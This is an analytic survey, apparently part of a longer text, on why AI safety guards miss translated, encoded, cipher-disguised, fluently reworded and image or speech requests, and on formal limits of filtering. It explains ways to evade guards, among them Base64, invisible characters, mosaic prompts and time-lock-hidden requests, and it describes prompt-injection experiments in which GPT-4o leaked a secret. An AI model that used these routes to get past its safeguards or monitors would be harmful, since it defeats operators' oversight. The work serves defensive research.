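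Translating a request can make a guard block more harmless actions, even when nobody has told the guard to be suspicious. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) translated the requests given to 17 guards for AI agents into five languages and compared the verdicts with the originals. Translation changed up to 12.1% of a guard's verdicts. None of the guards with 12 billion parameters or more missed more attacks in any language, but several blocked more harmless actions. One of them, Nemotron 3.5 30B, had a false positive rate 5.0 points higher in Amharic and 4.7 points higher in German. Smaller guards tended to let more attacks through.

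A five-point rise in the false positive rate means the guard blocks 50 more of every 1,000 harmless actions, and the people affected did nothing except use their own language. A rule against mixed text would similarly burden bilingual users, and attackers could avoid it by writing in a single language that the guard handles badly.

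## What happens when a request is encoded or disguised?

A sender can disguise a request while keeping to English by replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, applying a standard encoding or a cipher, or splitting the text into pieces for the model to join. A disguise helps the attacker when the model can read it but the guard can't reliably recognise harm in it.

### Mismatched generalization

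A model's own refusal training can have the same gap, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called *mismatched generalization* in *Jailbroken* (2023). During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous and varied collection of text. It then learns to refuse from far fewer and less varied examples. Large models pick up some common encodings during pretraining, but Wei and colleagues thought safety training probably contained no requests written that way. The model can then follow an encoded request without having learned to refuse one.

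One test used 32 harmful prompts and Base64, a standard encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the prompts in plain English and to 34% when both the request and the answer were in Base64. The rate was 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the answer was. Output guards therefore have to handle disguised text too.

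GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3% of the Base64-encoded prompts, but 91% of its responses were unclear because it couldn't decode the request. The vulnerability appeared only in the more capable model. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem. They argued for *safety-capability parity*, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. In the notation above, $G$ must contain all of $R$.

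Small guards are cheap to run but often can't read disguised text as well as the models they protect. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) separates guards that can't read a disguised request from guards that can read it but don't act on it. The researchers tested reading ability by giving encoded text to each guard's base model, the general model the guard was built from, and asking it to write out the plain version. The base models of two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, recovered at most 2% of the texts in each of ten encodings and ciphers. When the text was disguised with look-alike letters, Llama Guard 3's base model recovered 92% and WildGuard's recovered 75%. Training on better safety examples in plain English might help a guard with look-alike letters, but it can't teach the guard to judge a cipher it can't read.

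### The kinds of disguise

In *SoK* (October 2026), Damianakis and Psounis present PIAtlas, a taxonomy of *prompt injections*. These are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, that the model then follows. PIAtlas sorts attacks into six classes according to which part of the text the attacker changes. One class, obfuscation, changes how legible the text is to an inspector but keeps its meaning. Damianakis and Psounis say it exploits the gap between what defenses inspect and what the model can read.

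One taxonomy divides obfuscation into eight techniques. Attackers can alter individual characters, encode the text (including with ciphers), break it into fragments, bury it in noise, or attach a meaningless string. They can also write the instruction as data or code, switch to another language, or reword it. Most of these techniques leave text that looks odd to a program or a person, but a reworded instruction can look ordinary.

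Obfuscation is much more common among attackers who face a working defense than in researchers' test sets. Damianakis and Psounis found it in 5% of 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks, but in 69% of 4,000 templates sampled from a competition in which people could try repeatedly to beat the defenses of a simulated email assistant. Its frequent use doesn't prove that it worked, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this competition and one other achieved their goal. Only one of 13 publicly disclosed incidents clearly used obfuscation. Still, a guard that does well on the benchmarks has been tested little against the disguises these competitors chose.

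Even simple changes to characters can defeat commercial guards. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) applied 12 such changes to 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, then tested the results on six guards. Averaged over the changes, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield missed 72% of the injections and 60% of the jailbreaks, and Meta's Prompt Guard missed 70% and 73%. The least effective change was deleting random characters, which got 27% of injections and 8% of jailbreaks past the guards. One way of hiding text in invisible characters evaded detection every time.

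The first version of Protect AI's guard missed 77% of the altered injections, and the second, released five months later, missed 20%. Only two techniques still often evaded the second version, and both hide the text in invisible characters. Hackett and colleagues told the vendors about the attacks between February 2024 and April 2025, so current versions may do better.

### Whether the model can read the disguise

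Hackett and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the guard labelled the altered text harmless, so they measured the guard's miss rate, $m(v)$ in the notation for the general form of a conditional defense. The attacker also needs a high $u(v)$, the probability that the model gives a usable harmful answer, but many models read disguised text badly.

None of the open models tested in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct couldn't decode Base64 either. Two Qwen2.5 models could decode Base64, and when researchers gave them 150 harmful prompts encoded that way, about 21% of one model's answers and 18% of the other's scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

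Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Encoding and obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), the lowest rate among seven families of attack. Students who used no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 (6.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. Students often combined techniques in one conversation, so the 9.4% doesn't isolate the effect of encoding.

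These results are reassuring only about small models. More capable assistants can fail in deployment. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that encrypted instructions got past the safeguards of Grok and Gemini.

### Converting text to a standard form

An obvious remedy is *normalization*, which converts an input to one standard form before the guard checks it. A normalizer might replace look-alike letters with the usual ones, remove invisible characters and decode standard encodings. If $N$ is the normalizer and $c$ is the check, the defense becomes

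$$D(x) = c(N(x))$$

If a defense applies a normalizing function $N$ to each request $x$ before checking it, a disguise $T$ does not affect the check when $N(T(x)) = N(x)$, because the check receives the same text with or without the disguise.

The guard has to check a text after the last decoding step. If another part of the system decodes the text after the guard approves it, the model acts on something the guard never checked. Senders can also layer one encoding on top of another, so a guard that decodes only once is still checking encoded text. The order also matters in research on attacks. Damianakis and Psounis had their annotators decode hidden text before applying any other test, since the other tests need the plain instruction.

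*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make payments, reports how one scanner performed without a decoding step. The scanner detected look-alike letters, invisible characters and several other disguises. It missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding, and only partly caught instructions split across several fields. For layered encodings, the paper recommends decoding until the text stops changing and scanning again at every level, though the researchers did not test this.

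The guard and the model must also arrive at the same text, which is hard. The English word "deed" is a valid string in both Base64 and hexadecimal, another standard encoding, so the guard has to guess whether text is encoded. If it converts every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one, it will garble ordinary Russian. Text split into pieces is even harder to handle, because the sender may tell the model how to put the pieces together, and a guard would have to follow those instructions to reconstruct the text.

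The operator could give the model the normalized text instead of the original, so that the model and the defense work from the same characters. The model could still decode anything the normalizer missed. People who need the exact characters, for example to debug a program or ask what an encoded string means, would sometimes get wrong answers.

Another way to make the two readings agree is to let the model decode the request and to monitor its internal state. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 to read five ciphers. A monitor of its internal state ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 98.85% of the time, compared with 99.90% for plain text. *TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors the model as it writes, cut the average success rate of cipher attacks to about 14%.

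### The Framing Gap experiment

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested a normalizing guard against encodings it was not designed for. They built an agent that could read web pages and send data over the internet, gave it a made-up secret, and told it to send the secret only to one trusted address. The attacker controlled only a page that the agent had to summarize. The page contained instructions, either in plain text or disguised, to send the secret somewhere else. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the secret after reading this page but did not leak it after reading a clean version.

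The guards in this experiment checked what the agent tried to send. The first searched for the exact text of the secret. The second removed separators and undid several standard encodings before searching. Rahman and Kim ran 20 trials on GPT-4o for each form of the secret, and the table shows the share of trials in which it leaked.

| Form of the secret | Trials | No guard | Plain-text guard | Normalizing guard |
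|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 20 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Five disguises that the normalizing guard could undo | 100 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| A cipher held out from its design | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two other held-out encodings | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over the first 120 trials, the plain-text guard reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%, and all of that reduction came from trials without a disguise. The normalizing guard stopped every leak in the same 120 trials, but it let through 33.3% on the three held-out encodings (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 45.9%).

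The 33.3% leak rate overstates how well the normalizing guard worked, because the rate on those encodings was also 33.3% with no guard. Two of the three held-out encodings never produced a leak, even without the guard. GPT-4o couldn't write one of them, failing in all ten attempts when asked directly. It could write the other but didn't carry out the instruction as the page worded it. The third, a cipher, got past the guard in all 20 trials. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in this cipher and suggested that a later model might. GPT-4o wrote it correctly every time.

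The experiment tested one cipher on one model, which is a narrow basis for estimating a general failure rate. Rahman and Kim could have added the cipher to the guard's list and brought that row to zero. But the experiment does show how misleading a test can be when the same people choose the encodings and write the normalizer. The guard had a 0% failure rate on 120 trials but gave no protection against the next cipher the model could write.

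A different guard, a small model that read the incoming page, flagged all 30 pages it saw that used held-out encodings. These pages asked for the secret in readable English, and only the agent's output was disguised. But Rahman and Kim had told this guard exactly what kind of instruction to look for, so they treat its perfect score as an upper bound.

They also tried a guard that ignored the content and blocked anything sent to an address outside an approved list. No encoding can get around this rule, because the guard doesn't need to read the secret. The rule works only when the operator can list every legitimate destination, and it blocks harmless traffic to all others. It also can't be applied to ordinary jailbreaks, because the harmful answer goes to the user who asked for it.

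### Counting characters per token

Normalizers need a list of disguises, and attackers can invent ciphers that aren't on it. A filter for strange-looking text avoids this problem because it can detect that text is encoded without decoding it. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) built a filter of this kind that needs very little compute. It uses a *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it.

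Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by *byte-pair encoding*. This procedure starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text into a new unit. After many thousands of merges, common words and word parts have their own tokens. A cipher produces sequences of letters that were rare in the sample, so few merges apply and the tokenizer splits the text into short tokens.

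In one example, a passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple cipher. The average fell from about 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. The filter computes

$$\text{CPT}(x) = \frac{\text{number of characters in } x}{\text{number of tokens in } x}$$

and flags $x$ if the result is below a threshold. Since the system has to tokenize the input anyway, the filter adds almost no cost.

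Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and made five disguised versions of each. For each tokenizer, they chose the threshold that best separated the originals from the disguised versions. It ranged from 2.69 for the Qwen 3 tokenizer to 2.92 for GPT-4o's. The filter classified 99.7% to 99.9% of all prompts correctly, depending on the tokenizer, and at least 99.1% when tested on the originals and one type of disguise at a time. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens. Perplexity, an older measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, did not clearly separate the two groups on its own.

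The paper describes no separate test set, but fitting a single number to about 120,000 prompts leaves little room for overfitting. Two questions matter more: whether real traffic resembles those prompts, and how many harmless messages the filter would flag even with an accuracy above 99%. For each tokenizer, the accuracy was identical for four of the five disguises. Those comparisons share the same ordinary prompts, so most of the errors were probably ordinary prompts that the filter flagged. If so, an accuracy of 99.6% would mean a false positive rate of about 0.8%, because half the prompts in each comparison are ordinary. If one message in 1,000 were a disguised attack, the filter would then flag about eight harmless messages for every attack.

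### Who gets flagged by mistake

The false positive rate is likely to be higher for people who don't write ordinary English. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the filter became much worse at telling disguised English from normal Chinese or Arabic. To address this, they added a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English. It splits each Chinese or Arabic character into fragments that are meaningless on their own, and the decoded fragments are together longer than the original text. The filter can use the ratio of the two lengths to recognize text in such a script and avoid mistaking it for a cipher.

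The repair makes the filter depend on script, which the sender controls. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised text in Chinese or Arabic, because they saw no concrete evidence that such attacks succeed. The second tokenizer also does little for a language such as Zulu, which uses plain Latin letters but is scarce in training data. Tokenizers tend to cut such languages into short pieces, much as they do ciphers. Source code, which is full of symbols and invented names, might look suspicious for a similar reason. *Broken-Token* gives no results for languages like Zulu or for source code.

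Many harmless requests contain encoded text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, pairs risky examples of disguised text with harmless ones. The harmless examples include a request to decode a greeting in Base64, a question about why web addresses use a code for a space, and a customer's order number that mixes letters and digits. A filter that checks only the form of the text would treat both examples in a pair the same way.

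False alarms become a bigger problem when the filter looks for a short disguised passage inside a normal message. The average over the whole message may stay above the threshold, so Zychlinski and Kainan suggest computing it over a small window that slides along the text, using five tokens as an example. An order number, a password or an unusual surname could fill much of such a window, and a long message contains hundreds of windows, each of which could trigger a false alarm. They don't report a false positive rate for this version.

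### Disguises that look like ordinary text

An attacker can avoid the filter by writing normal sentences. Hackett and colleagues also tested attacks that use software to find and alter the words that most influence a guard. The most effective of these, which replaced words with others of similar meaning, evaded the guards for 46% of prompt injections and 48% of jailbreaks on average. Most of the character changes had higher success rates, but text made of real words has about the usual number of characters per token, so the filter would have little to detect.

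Rahman and Kim found that fluently worded injections could succeed where encoded ones failed. GPT-4o ignored an injected instruction to leak information in all 20 trials when the page gave it in Base64, and it resisted nine other overt kinds of injection just as well. Eight other pages, most of which presented the leak as a routine technical step, succeeded in 40% of 160 trials, and the two most effective wordings succeeded every time.

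GPT-4o seems to have taken the injected text in these pages for part of its task, so the pages didn't have to overcome a refusal. It leaked the secret about as often when Rahman and Kim removed the instruction to protect it. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 attempts with similar pages, and the experiment couldn't show why. But all the successful pages were in readable English, so a filter for strange text would have found nothing to flag. It would also find nothing strange in a harmful request phrased as a metaphor.

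## Is there a limit on what a filter can catch?

A developer can add any known cipher to a filter's list, but an attacker can then invent another. Several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that no filter can catch every such cipher. Their proofs rest on different assumptions, and some practical defenses aren't covered by any of the proofs.

### Filtering by meaning and by form

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses "censorship" to mean any method of restricting a model's inputs or outputs. The provider has a set $P$ of permissible texts, and the filter replaces any text outside $P$ with a permissible one, such as a refusal. Some rules are *syntactic*, meaning they concern the text's form. For example, a program can enforce a ban on a list of slurs by searching for them. Other rules, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activity, are *semantic*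 because they depend on what the text means.

A semantic rule might block code that would act as malware, but whether code does so depends on what happens when it runs. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can classify all code correctly.

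Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues concede this in *Position* (2024), a revised version of the paper, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem stays hard in practice. The theorem also allows a filter that errs in only one direction, such as one that blocks every program it can't verify as safe. That filter would never pass malware, but it would block a lot of harmless code. The 2024 version extends the conclusion to text in general, but the proof covers only descriptions of programs, not text such as a recipe or a threatening letter.

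A second proof by Glukhov and colleagues, about filters that check only the model's answer, avoids the memory problem because it holds for texts of limited length. They argue that if an answer is impermissible, so is an encoded version that the recipient can decode. A filter that judges by meaning should therefore classify both the same way, a property called invariance. For any impermissible text $y$ and permissible text $z$, some reversible code turns $y$ into $z$. If the model can apply any code the user asks for, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse, then $z$ might be an encoded version of $y$ and the filter has to block it. The same reasoning applies to every permissible text, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

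The proof assumes that a filter should block any text that could have a hidden meaning, but some of the codes it relies on would be useless to an attacker. A user would already need a weapon recipe to specify a code that turns it into a particular thank-you letter. An ordinary cipher does not require knowing the message in advance, and Glukhov and colleagues expect real attackers to use codes of this general kind. But its output usually looks strange, so a filter can refuse it, though this will cause some false positives.

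### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

Filters that classify by form also have a limit. Glukhov and colleagues describe a *mosaic prompt*, in which a user requests permissible pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something impermissible. For example, ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, consists largely of functions that also have ordinary uses. A filter that checks each conversation separately can classify every piece correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

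The user has to know how the pieces fit together. A model that supplies single letters reveals nothing forbidden, because anyone who could arrange them into a forbidden text would already know that text. This method probably helps people most when they understand the overall plan but lack the skill to produce some of its parts.

In an extreme version of this idea, Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that allows only two different answers. One answer can stand for 0 and the other for 1, so each conversation can reveal one bit of a forbidden text. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, and the model would have to work from an identical text every time. A filter on outputs therefore cannot guarantee secrecy if it allows more than one answer, although anyone watching the account would notice this attack long before it finished.

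### Guards that are cheaper than the model

A second argument, from Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, concerns computing power. A guard checks every request, so it has to be fast and use little computation. The model behind it can use far more on the same text. Some requests will therefore take more computation to understand than the guard can use, but less than the model can. Fairoze and colleagues call this difference *resource asymmetry*, and they exploited it in the deployed chat products of four companies.

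A guard has a resource gap when it has the ability to detect an attack but must reach a verdict before it can finish the work. This differs from a gap in ability, which better training might close. The small guards in *Unread or Unenforced?*, for example, could not decode most ciphers. A tester can tell the two gaps apart by giving the guard unlimited time. Fairoze and colleagues tried 14 guard models on 4,000 attack prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, detected all the attacks that exploit a resource gap, but took about 70 times as long as the fast classifiers.

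That delay might still be acceptable if only suspicious requests went to the slow guard. If the guard checked one request in a hundred, the average delay would be about 1.7 times that of the fast classifier alone. The fast classifier would only need to detect that a request might contain something hidden, without understanding it. The filter that counts characters per token does this for many ciphers. Fairoze and colleagues object that encoding tasks are common in harmless use and that an attacker can present one as something else, such as a word puzzle. They also acknowledge that they have not proved that undoing their own disguises takes any minimum amount of computation, so a guard might find a shortcut for any particular one.

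For a hidden request to get past every filter that has fewer resources than the model it protects, the request must look completely ordinary and there must be no shortcut for decoding it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that both conditions can be met under certain assumptions.

### Time-lock puzzles

The proof relies on a *time-lock puzzle*, a way of locking a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The sender multiplies two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$. The key to the message is

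$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Anyone can find $s$ by starting with $r$ and squaring $t$ times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The sender knows $p$ and $q$, so they can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

As a small example, let $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Then $n = 77$ and $2^{10} = 1024$, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The sender computes $2^4 = 16$ in two squarings, while everyone else needs ten. With realistic numbers, $t$ can be in the billions while the sender's work stays small. Cryptographers have looked for a faster method for outsiders for decades without finding one, but nobody has proved that none exists.

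### The theorems on filtering

Ball and colleagues consider a filter with *black-box access* to the model. Its designers can send prompts to the model and study the answers, but they cannot inspect its architecture or its weights, the numbers that training sets. The filter also has to accept ordinary prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. The proof represents ordinary users by a program $G$ that writes varied, harmless prompts. For any such $G$ and any model $M$, there exist an adversarial prompt writer $G'$ and a modified model $M'$ such that:

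1. when $G'$ hides a harmful request in a prompt, $M'$ responds as $M$ would to the same request in the open;
2. $M'$ behaves exactly like $M$ on nearly all prompts from $G$;
3. no filter that runs much faster than $M'$ can distinguish the prompts of $G'$ from those of $G$ by more than a small margin.

The proof uses the fact that language models write by choosing randomly among likely next tokens. $G'$ writes the same way as $G$, but uses a locked message in place of the random numbers. Because the locked message looks random, the text is as natural as any other prompt. $M'$ recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle that locks the message, and answers the request inside. A filter could recover the numbers too, but it would not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the numbers look random.

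Ball and colleagues prove related results for other filters, each with its own assumptions.

| What the filter checks | What the proof assumes about the model | Filters ruled out | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Built to find and open hidden puzzles | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompt | Shares a secret key with the attacker | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions exist |
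| Prompt | Has a public key that the attacker uses | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption exists |
| Prompt and answer | Built to hide harm in its answers | All efficient filters, including some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers usually treat "polynomial-time" computations as feasible, so the second and third results cover filters more powerful than the model. Both results require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

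The result on filtering answers also assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the text. The proof represents harm by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take much longer to compute than either has time for. One can think of this measure as the consequences of acting on the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build.

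Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on, as a normalizer does. It connects these filters to *watermarks*, hidden signals in text that survive a certain range of edits. If a watermark can survive every edit the filter may make, so can a hidden request. A filter that rewrote prompts more drastically would fall outside the theorem, but it might also change what honest users asked.

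### What the theorems imply about a deployed model

Public accounts have sometimes claimed more than the theorems prove. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT that year, more carefully states that for every honest model $M$ there exists a malicious replacement $M'$ that defeats the filter. This doesn't mean that an attacker can get past the filter on a model that a company has trained. The proof builds $M'$ by adding a special routine to $M$, and there is no obvious reason that ordinary training would produce such a routine.

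In the version published the following year, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the use of a constructed model. An outside body that filters a model without access to its internals needs a filter that works for any model, so one counterexample rules out a guarantee. They recommend giving government auditors access to the weights. The argument holds for a regulator facing a secretive company, but it matters less to a company that filters its own model, which it can inspect and test.

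They also argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw that experts had considered theoretical to steal over $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. The attacks by Fairoze and colleagues are better evidence, since they worked on unmodified models. But Fairoze and colleagues point out that their attacks have no formal connection to the theorem. The attacks show that some current models can do extra work to uncover a hidden request, but not that the request can be made indistinguishable from ordinary text.

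The 2026 version adds an experiment with two small guards and 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the original prompts and between 66% and 88% of the disguised versions. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 79% and between 78% and 92%. Neither guard needed extra computation to read the undisguised prompts, so those failures reflect ordinary weakness. The higher rates for disguised prompts could equally come from a lack of ability, which the theorem does not cover.

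### The rate of failure

The theorem is a worst-case result. If a company deployed $M'$, anyone who knew how $G'$ worked could get past a fast filter almost every time. But the theorem can't be used to estimate how often a filter would fail on an ordinary model, because it is compatible with any failure rate, including zero.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tried to measure the lowest rate of harmful answers a filter can achieve. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never impossible. In their experiments, a filter could query the model up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per prompt before choosing an answer. With one type of filter, the share of harmful answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter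 Nemotron model, the figures were 24%, 12% and 9%.

Dutt and colleagues interpret the flattening as a "harm floor" that more filtering cannot remove. But the rate for the larger model was still falling when the experiment stopped. The experiment also used a keyword-based program to decide which answers were harmful. If it mislabelled some harmless answers as harmful, even a perfect filter would appear to have a floor. The filter had to choose one of the model's answers, whereas a real guard can reject them all. Dutt and colleagues say their results do not show that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are inevitably unsafe.

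### Ways around the theorems

The theorem on prompts relies on the black-box assumption, so it doesn't apply to a guard that reads the model's internal state. $M'$ has to unlock the hidden request before answering it, so a monitor inside the model can read the unlocked request without repeating the work. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that such monitors also have a worst-case limit. Suppose a model misbehaves on inputs selected by a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. If one-way functions exist, Haralambiev argues, no polynomial-time monitor can predict the misbehaviour much better than chance. The proof assumes that an outsider could compute the internal state from the input. But the model has to use the key to decide when to misbehave, so its internal state should contain that decision. The proof therefore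 doesn't seem to rule out a monitor that reads the right part of the model, although finding that part may be hard.

If the guard has as much computation as the model, the assumption of a speed gap no longer holds. Marinov and Fitzgerald confirm in their notes that the main theorem does not rule out an equally powerful filter, though an attacker might find inputs that fool it. They leave such filters aside because the operator could use a filter as capable as the model in place of the model, and because it would be just as hard to align. Neither reason is decisive. A guard only has to return a verdict, which is easier to train and test than open-ended help, and a second check may help the operator even if a copy of the same model does it. The main drawback is that the computation for each request could roughly double.

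The theorem doesn't establish Ball and colleagues' 2026 conclusion that the resources invested in safety "must match or exceed" those invested in capability. It rules out filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $t is the number of steps the model takes per token and $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, a guard that does 1% as much work as a model with $t = 10^{12}$ takes $10^{10}$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, the limit would be about $10^6$ steps and the theorem would not cover this guard. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.9, the limit would be about $6 \times 10^{10}$ steps and the theorem would cover it. This example is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes how running times grow, not their exact values.

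Only steps that have to happen one after another matter here. Ball and colleagues illustrate the speed gap by noting that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the models it might protect. But size is an imperfect measure of sequential work, because a guard that reasons for thousands of tokens before its verdict may close more of the gap than a much larger one that answers immediately.

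A filter can also check the answer, which drops the assumption that it judges only the prompt. A weapon recipe in plain English is easy to recognise, however well the request for it was hidden. Ball and colleagues' theorem on answers still applies when the harm is hard to recognise, as in the business plan. If the answer is encoded, an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer, can look in the prompt for the encoding instructions. Glukhov and colleagues agree that their all-or-nothing result doesn't cover filters that check both, but the undecidability of program behaviour and the problem of mosaic prompts remain.

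An operator can defend against mosaic prompts by examining a user's conversations together. This drops the assumption that the filter judges each piece alone, but it reduces privacy, and an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or providers. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, with controls on who may use which tools and data.

### Intelligence and judgment

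Ball and colleagues (2025) draw the philosophical conclusion that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". They compare a filtered model to a brain in a vat, whose thoughts other machines inspect before letting them affect the world. Their criticism extends to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals, as a guardrail for more agentic systems. They argue that a guardrail weaker than the system it watches will miss some harmful prompts, while an equally strong one leaves little reason to use the untrusted system.

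The theorems show only that a judge much faster than the model, with no access to its internals, cannot be guaranteed to work for every possible model. The main theorem does not rule out a separate judge with comparable computing power or access to the model's internal state, and either would still separate judgment from intelligence. Ball and colleagues also infer from the theorem on answers that judging harm sometimes requires acting in the world. That would be a poor test for irreversible harm, and a filter can instead refuse whatever it cannot evaluate, though this would block some useful answers. The 2026 version drops the phrase about judgment from its title and abstract, though the lecture notes from that April still call it the paper's guiding slogan.

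Having the model itself judge requests would not be enough either. GPT-4 could both read Base64 and refuse harmful requests, but its refusal training did not fully extend to requests written in Base64, a failure called mismatched generalization.

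## Do safeguards built for text work on images and speech?

Senders can also put a request in an image or have a program read it aloud, instead of typing it. Researchers call text, images, video and speech *modalities*, and a model that accepts more than one is *multimodal*.

### How pictures and sound reach a language model

Many multimodal models are text models with extra parts attached. An *encoder*, a separate network, turns a picture or recording into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A *projector* converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model processes the converted vectors and the text tokens as one sequence.

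The text model has often learned to refuse harmful requests before developers attach the parts that process images or speech. But a photograph of a weapon may produce vectors very different from those for the word "weapon", so the model may not connect the photograph with what it learned to refuse. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and Payani, 2025) found that models with a larger gap between image and text representations were less safe. The gap arose in pretraining and remained after fine-tuning. Narrowing it reduced the rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.3% in experiments on three older open models.

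Models seem to use largely the same refusal mechanism across modalities. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, gave spoken requests to Qwen2.5-Omni and scored how strongly it leaned towards refusing, with positive scores meaning refusal. Removing the refusal direction from a middle layer of the language model lowered the average score for harmful requests from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector changed the score by only 0.013. A direction computed from typed prompts had 99% of the effect of one computed from speech. All the speech was synthesized from typed prompts, so the model may have relied on something like an internal transcript. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions computed from text also work on images when added to the model's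 internal state.

Safeguards therefore probably fail on pictures and recordings when these don't activate the mechanism, as happened with languages. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten vision-language models for individual neurons that cause refusal. They found 48 to 130 per model for harmful text but at most nine for harmful pictures. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average and refusal of harmful pictures with a neutral question by 20 points, so the models were refusing pictures partly through the text neurons. The models could still have a separate mechanism for pictures if it is spread over many neurons.

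### The same requests as text, pictures and speech

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms that use text, images, video and speech. They tested whether the model could describe what it saw or heard, and counted only the requests it had understood. This removes most of the ambiguity that garbled requests cause in the studies of translation.

The table shows the share of understood requests to which MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave a harmful answer. Pan and colleagues chose this open model for their training experiments because it was unsafe. The second and third columns show two versions of the model that were given extra safety training with the same method but different data.

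| Form of the request | Original model | Trained on text | Trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 15.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Words in an image | 62.3% | 40.5% | 15.6% |
| Speech | 49.8% | 26.8% | 16.9% |
| Words in an image, with speech | 61.3% | 40.1% | 20.1% |

Training on text helped with every form of input, so refusals partly carry over from text. Training on images and text helped much more, even with speech, which that data didn't contain. Training on both also lowered the model's score on a general test from 44.8% to 42.6%.

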